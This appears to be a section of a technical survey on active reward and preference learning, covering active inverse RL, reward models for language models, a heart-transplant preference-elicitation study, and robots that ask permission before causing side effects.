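A system can also choose which demonstrations to request. In active inverse reinforcement learning, it picks a starting state and asks the user to show what they would do from there. This is useful for a self-driving car, because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving records but easy to set up in a simulator.

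Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two aims that earlier work often ran together. One is to learn the reward function, for which they choose the starting state s₀ that maximises

I(τ; r | s₀)

This is the expected information that the demonstration τ will give about the reward r. The other is to learn a good policy, for which they maximise

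I(τ; E | s₀)

where E records how good the system's current policy is. For each state and each alternative action, E shows whether switching to that action would gain nothing, gain less than ε(1 − γ), or gain at least that much. If the policy loses less than ε(1 − γ) in every state, its total regret is below ε, because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the user can start a demonstration from either of two depots. The first offers a choice between A and C, and the second between B and C. A demonstration from the second depot gives 1 bit about the rewards, and one from the first gives 0.54 bits. But if the cart always leaves from the first depot, knowing whether B is better than C won't improve its policy. Bajgar and colleagues have a version of the policy rule that weights each state by how often the system's policy visits it, which would select the demonstration from the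 first depot.

They prove that the policy rule eventually finds a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has three steps:

1. If no policy meets this standard yet, there is a state where the system's policy has a real chance of making a costly mistake.
2. A noisy user would behave differently in that state depending on whether the policy is right, so a demonstration there gives at least a certain minimum of information.
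3. The system's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain that minimum only a limited number of times.

According to Bajgar and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. But the limit is very loose. For the cart's three routes, with β = 1, ε = 1, δ = 0.1 and no discounting, it allows about 47,500 demonstrations.

The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. On a 10 by 10 grid where trips could start in only two places, the weighted policy rule reached zero regret within 50 single-action demonstrations. The reward rule did worse because it also selected queries about parts of the grid that didn't matter. On an 8 by 8 grid where trips could start anywhere, both rules performed about as well as an earlier rule that selects queries where the policy's regret could be high. Learning the policy rather than the reward therefore matters most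 when the policy uses only a small part of the environment.

Bajgar and colleagues also show how earlier rules can waste demonstrations. A rule from 2009 selects states where the user's action probabilities are uncertain. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. The first action is clearly best, but the probability that a noisy user will take it is uncertain, so the rule may select this state instead of one where the best action is unknown.

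A 2023 rule selects demonstrations that are likely to pass through states where the user's next action is hard to predict. One test grid included a jail that nobody could leave, where every action was equally good. The user's actions there were completely random, so the rule selected demonstrations from the jail every time and gained no information. Both of Bajgar and colleagues' rules found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations. Demonstrations from the jail are uninformative for the same reason as a comparison of route A with itself. In both cases, the user's answer is unpredictable because the options are equally good.

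### Reward functions that are not weighted sums

To calculate information gain, a system usually draws many reward functions from its current distribution. This is easy when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but such a reward may be too simple. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues give the example of a robot playing a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. A weighted sum would need several features, such as the distance to each target. Their method uses a Gaussian process, which can learn curved relationships, and needs only the speed and angle of the shot. They also derive a formula for information gain that doesn't require sampling whole reward functions.

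Neural networks are harder because a distribution over their weights takes so many numbers to describe. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use networks with two layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone have 4,096 weights, so a table of how each pair of weights varies together would have more than 16 million entries. They instead describe the network with 200 numbers, which a fixed linear formula converts into a full set of weights. They keep a normal distribution over the 200 numbers and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

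They tested this method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each. Overall, the method predicted new comparisons as well as or better than four other ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. It was also about five times as fast as training an ensemble of separate networks, mainly because it doesn't have to revisit old answers.

Zhou and Biyik compared information gain with two simpler rules, one of which picks the comparison that the sampled networks disagree about most. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random questions with all five ways of measuring uncertainty. But better reward models didn't clearly lead to better behaviour. When they trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies from all the methods that chose their questions performed similarly, either as well as or slightly worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

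Most of the answers came from a formula. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from many people instead, none of the methods predicted those answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in what people wanted, which a single normal distribution can't represent.

### Fewer labels for language models

Training a language model on human preferences takes many comparisons, and in fields such as medicine each one may need an expert. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask how few comparisons a system needs to identify the better response in every pair in a dataset. They model the difference in reward between two responses as z·θ, where z describes how the responses differ and θ holds the unknown weights. The system only needs to know whether z·θ is positive or negative for each pair.

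Many earlier methods ask about the pair with the most uncertain difference. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the highest value of

D(z) − |z·θ̂|

where θ̂ is the current estimate and D(z) is the margin of error. Suppose the system estimates one difference as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.3, give or take 1. The first estimate is less precise, but the difference is certainly positive. It scores 2 − 3 = −1. The second scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the system asks about that pair.

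To show how many labels this can save, they analyse a case with d separate unknown differences, all equal to 1 except one, which has a small value ε. A method that chooses by margin of error alone keeps asking about all d pairs until it has resolved the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The new method stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels for the first method and 200 for the new one.

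They then tried the method on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model. The resulting reward model predicted held-out judgements more accurately than those trained with five alternatives, including random selection. It also did better at picking the best of eight responses to a prompt, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun didn't use their reward model to train a language model, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve the trained model.

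This approach selects the close calls that Bıyık and colleagues try to avoid. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 0.1, the annotator picks the better response only 52.5% of the time, so the system needs many nearly random answers to learn which is better. Ranking every pair correctly requires those answers, but getting this pair wrong adds only 0.1 to regret. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the responses, not just identify the best one. That is a fair objection to looking only at the best response, but it doesn't explain why near-ties should receive most of the labels.

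### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a system that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons should use the demonstrations first, so that it can choose comparisons based on what it has already learned. This can go wrong if the demonstrations were careless. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then infer that the user doesn't mind the cup passing close to people, and have to use its first few questions to correct that mistake.

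Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, first sort the features into three groups. An earlier method of theirs detects which features the user demonstrated consistently and which the user neglected, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. The system keeps what it learned about the consistently demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about them without a special rule.

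In simulations of two kitchen and desk tasks, the resulting behaviour earned 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions. The advantage was larger with fewer questions because standard active learning eventually corrected its mistaken beliefs too.

The system can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting beliefs and these explanations led to significantly better rewards after ten questions, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. However, the researchers told the system which features had been neglected, so the study didn't test what happens when the system has to infer this. In the simulations, it sometimes discarded good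 information because it wrongly classed a feature as neglected.

Explanations can also narrow the answers too much. If the user thinks only about the distance to people, their choices don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions but made the results worse later. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features themselves.

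The environment also limits what a question can reveal. If every route on a map is paved, no comparison can show how the user feels about grass. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), a delivery robot asks about imaginary maps. The system draws several possible reward functions from its current distribution, finds the best route under each, and picks the pair of routes whose comparison would give the most information. It then changes the terrain or the streets and repeats the search to find the map with the best question. In simulations, the method learned the reward with fewer questions than two earlier approaches, and the learned rewards worked better on new maps.

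## Asking about single decisions or long-run outcomes

Even a well-chosen question can mislead the system if the user answers a different one. In the corridor example, the step's own reward is 0, but a user may value it at 9 because a delivery worth 10 comes one step later. If the system asks whether the step is worth at least 5, this user says yes, and the system records a false lower bound.

Comparing complete trips avoids the mistake. Let c be the reward for each step in the corridor, with γ = 0.9. Delivering at once is worth c + 9, and waiting one step first is worth 1.9c + 8.1. If the user prefers to deliver at once, the system can infer that c is at most 1 without asking the user to estimate it.

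| Question about | Example | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A single reward | Is a step in the corridor worth at least 5? | The step alone, ignoring where it leads |
| An action | Should the cart wait or go on? | Everything likely to follow each action |
| A trajectory | Deliver now, or wait a step and then deliver? | One course of events, with all its details |
| A policy's overall results | 50 deliveries a week with five late, or 45 with none late? | Trade-offs between totals |
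| A permission | May the cart cross the lawn? | Whether one change is acceptable |

Regan and Boutilier note that comparing policies directly also separates reward from long-run value, but is demanding. Trajectories are more concrete, though they may contain irrelevant detail. Regan and Boutilier suggest summarising a trajectory by counting the events that matter, or showing how many such events a policy would produce on average.

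These questions differ mostly in what people must do to answer them. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models the answer to a question about a state, a trajectory's return or a comparison as a weighted sum of rewards plus random error. This formula doesn't show which question a person would find easier. The form of the answer can also affect how easy a question is. In their study of sliders, Wilde and colleagues found that people considered a plain choice with an "about equal" option slightly easier than using a slider, although the slider gave better results.

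A system can also ask why the user made a choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) follows each comparison of trajectories with a question about features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks about reward functions, since there are usually far fewer plausible reward functions than trajectories. The user can judge each reward function by the behaviour it produces. That behaviour is optimal for some reward, so it should be easier to understand than a random trajectory.

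### Comparing patients or comparing results

In their study of heart transplants, Zilberstein and colleagues asked people about overall outcomes. Current US policy sorts patients into 68 priority tiers by medical status, blood match and distance from the donor. A newer system, already in use for lungs, gives each patient a score instead. To set the weights in that score, organisers asked people which of two patient attributes should matter more. Other researchers have asked which of two patients should receive an organ.

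Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone may favour the sicker patient because they want fewer deaths on the waiting list. But a very sick patient may live only a short time after the operation, and the effect on later patients depends on which hearts become available. The respondent has to guess these consequences, which a simulation can estimate. As in the corridor problem, the answer mixes what the person wants with a prediction of how to get it.

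The argument is strongest if people care only about results. Someone who believes that the sickest patient has a right to the next heart, whatever the overall results, can't express that by comparing totals.

The study used six measures:

- life-years gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among waiting patients who don't receive a transplant
- the share of waiting patients who receive a transplant within a year
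- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels

In one question, option B offered more life-years per heart than option A (10.4 against 9.7) and better survival on the waiting list (67.4% against 53.5%), but a lower transplant rate for disadvantaged communities (57.2% against 62.6%). Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call". Weighing six measures at once is still hard, and Braziunas and Boutilier think it is about the most people can manage.

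### Finding the weights in two phases

The method rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these measures, w·x. Some such assumption is needed to keep the number of questions manageable. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility can be any function that never falls when a measure improves, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of measures.

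In the first phase, the system asks up to 30 questions. It keeps the set of weights that fit the answers so far, allowing for small errors, and finds a central point well away from the set's boundaries. It then makes up two outcomes that are equally good under the central weights but differ where the remaining uncertainty is greatest, so either answer removes a large part of the set. This works quickly at first but can stall when the system needs high accuracy, and nobody can predict how many questions it will take.

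The second phase finds the weights by searching for the user's favourite outcome, since the two match when each is scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Suppose there are two measures and the weights are in the ratio 4 to 3, which scales to (0.8, 0.6). If every outcome on offer is scaled the same way, the best one is (0.8, 0.6) itself, with a value of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The outcome (1, 0) is worth only 0.8, and (0, 1) only 0.6.

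With six measures, the system starts with a grid of millions of candidate outcomes and repeats three steps:

1. It draws a small random sample and has the user rank it through pairwise comparisons.
2. Each step up the ranking is a change that the user considers an improvement. If some combination of these improvements would turn a candidate into the top-ranked outcome, that candidate can't be better, so the system discards it.
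3. It also discards any candidate that can't beat the top-ranked outcome under any weights that survived the first phase.

For d measures and an error of at most ε in the weights, the expected number of questions is at most of order

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

plus the questions from the first phase. No method that always succeeds can need fewer than order d log(1/ε) in the worst case. Both results assume error-free answers. An existing method comes closer to the lower limit, and in simulations it needed about as many questions as the two-phase method. But when the simulated users made errors, the two-phase method's weights were about 30% more accurate. It also needed fewer questions than either phase alone or a method that chose questions by minimax regret.

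### What the participants wanted

The 26 participants came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people quit after an average of about eight questions. Forty questions may therefore be too many for a large share of users, and the people who finished may be unusually patient. The results don't represent the views of transplant patients or the general public.

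Each participant then answered ten random test questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. If we also accept predictions that were wrong by no more than 0.1 in utility, the first figure rises to 91.2%, so most of the errors were on fairly close calls.

A weighted sum might miss rules such as "never let survival fall below 80%". To check for this, Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models the answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of these participants' test answers. The language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1% without the learned weights, and at most 79.2% with them. The test therefore gives no reason to abandon the weighted sum. But the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130, and two of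 the language models were small, so a stronger one might find something that the weighted sum misses.

The researchers combined the participants' preferences by averaging their weights. An outcome's value under the average weights equals its average value to the participants, so maximising it maximises average utility. Averaging requires putting everyone's weights on a common scale, and choosing that scale means deciding how much each person counts. Averaging also hides disagreement. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have given it far more weight than the average.

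### From weights to a transplant policy

The researchers used the average weights to find the best allocation of hearts in records from January to March 2019, knowing in advance which donors and patients would arrive. They trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December.

| | Average weight | Current policy | Most life-years first | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
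|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
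| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | – | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight optimum | – | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy reached 0.95 of the hindsight optimum, against 0.66 for current US policy. Both scores use the elicited utility, which only the optimised policy was trained to maximise. They therefore measure how well each policy serves these 26 people's average preferences, as far as the weights capture them. Still, the optimised policy did better on every measure except distance, so most people would probably prefer its results if the simulation is accurate.

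The questions account for little of the improvement. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most life-years to gain reached 0.92 without asking any questions. The elicited weights added another 0.03, mainly through more transplants for the two disadvantaged groups.

### When the available policies change

Zilberstein and colleagues learned the weights instead of only looking for a policy with low max regret. The available policies will change as medicine and the donor supply change, and a low regret bound for one set of policies may not hold for another.

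Suppose there are two measures with weights w and 1 − w, and the system has no information about w. Policy P scores 0.6 on both measures and policy Q scores 0.5 on both. P is better whatever w is, so its max regret is zero and there is no reason to query the user. Then a new policy becomes available, scoring 0.9 on the first measure and 0.2 on the second. Its value is 0.2 + 0.7w, so choosing P could now lose as much as 0.3. If the system had already estimated w to within 0.05, its estimate of the difference in value between the new policy and P would be off by at most 0.035, and choosing by that estimate could lose no more than that.

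The system can still use regret to guide its questions if it calculates regret over a wide enough set of outcomes. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if the set contains every outcome on the scale used in the second phase, the largest regret equals half the square of the largest possible error in the weights. Reducing that regret to 0.00125 guarantees weights accurate to within 0.05.

Accurate weights carry over only if the same measures still matter in the same way. They would not help with a policy that raised a new concern, such as cost. The reward can also still be ambiguous when a system learns from behaviour in a single environment.

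### When only one decision matters

If the system has one decision to make and will never reuse the weights, learning all of them wastes questions. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice between two kinds of drug for Parkinson's disease. The drugs affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and hallucinations. Clinicians would compare pairs of outcome profiles, much as the heart study's participants did, but the aim is only to learn which drug is better for each patient.

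For a patient with characteristics x, let Ψ(x) be the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome under the first drug to the outcome under the second. The system recommends the first drug if Ψ(x) is above one half. It chooses the question whose answer should give the most information about Ψ(x), averaged over the patients who need a recommendation. A question with a very uncertain answer still scores zero on this measure if the trade-off it concerns doesn't affect the choice of drug.

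Giordani and colleagues tested this with a simulated clinician and 2,000 partly simulated patients. In one version, the first drug reduced tremor but harmed cognition, especially in older patients. After 80 comparisons, the policy's regret was about a quarter of what it was under a standard rule that tries to learn the clinician's preferences as a whole. When the two drugs had nearly the same effects, the rules did about equally well.

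A third drug might still involve trade-offs that the system never asked about. Giordani and colleagues warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for kinds of patients who are rare in the target group.

### Asking for permission

Some users have already given the system a goal and a way to measure progress, but haven't said what it may disturb along the way. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The robot may change some features of the building and must not change others. For the rest, its permission is unknown, so it treats them as forbidden until the user allows the change.

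To avoid pointless questions, the robot first works out which unknown features could matter. It plans as if everything were allowed, and finds that the best route dirties a carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, and finds a route that requires moving a box and opening a door. It keeps planning with different combinations of these features forbidden until no new features appear. If none of the plans moves a second box, the robot doesn't ask about that box.

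The user may allow only a few questions, so the robot chooses them by minimax regret. Regret here is the extra time that a different set of questions could have saved. Suppose the robot has a permitted route that takes 10 minutes, while crossing the carpet would take 4, opening the door 7, and opening the door and moving the box 6. If the robot asks only about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door allowed, so asking about the door would have saved 3 minutes. If it asks only about the door, it could miss a saving of 6 minutes, so it should ask about the carpet. With two questions, it should ask about the carpet and the door, which leaves a maximum regret of 1 minute.

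Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets each. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over a greedy rule was largest when all ten carpets could matter and the robot could ask about four. Choosing the questions with a faster approximation might make the robot miss a quicker route, but would not make it less safe, because it would still change nothing without permission.

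The problem is harder when no route is known to be permitted. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) try to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. Suppose there are two plans. Both open a door, but one also crosses a carpet and the other also moves a box. The user would allow the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. Asking first about the change most likely to be allowed takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about the door takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans.

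Their simpler rule takes account of both possible answers. The plans can be blocked in two ways, by a ban on the door or by a ban on both the carpet and the box. The score for a question is

P(yes) × share of blocks that a yes removes + P(no) × share of plans that a no rules out

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the carpet scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The rule can lead to more questions than necessary when a safe plan is unlikely. If the door has a 90% chance of permission and the carpet and box have 10% each, the rule still starts with the door and takes 2.71 questions on average. A second rule, which also estimates whether a safe plan exists, starts with the carpet or the box and takes 2.09 on average.

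In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. With 14 carpets, they were far faster than finding the exact best question, which took about 41 seconds each time. The second rule did best in larger buildings with 40 carpets.

A permission question is easy to understand and doesn't require the user to put a value on anything. But a yes-or-no answer can't express a trade-off, such as allowing a dirty carpet only if it saves ten minutes. The user may also need to think ahead, since opening a door may be harmless in itself but may let the cat out.

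In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learns whether an action's side effects are absent, mild or severe, and assigns penalties of 0, 5 or 10, which it weighs against its task. It can ask for approval, corrections, rankings or demonstrations, and favours those that the user is likely to give and that take little effort.

The kind of feedback affects what the robot can learn about harm. If the robot asks which of two actions is safer and both are harmful, the user picks one at random and the robot labels that action acceptable. If the robot instead asks the user to approve or reject each action, the user can reject both.
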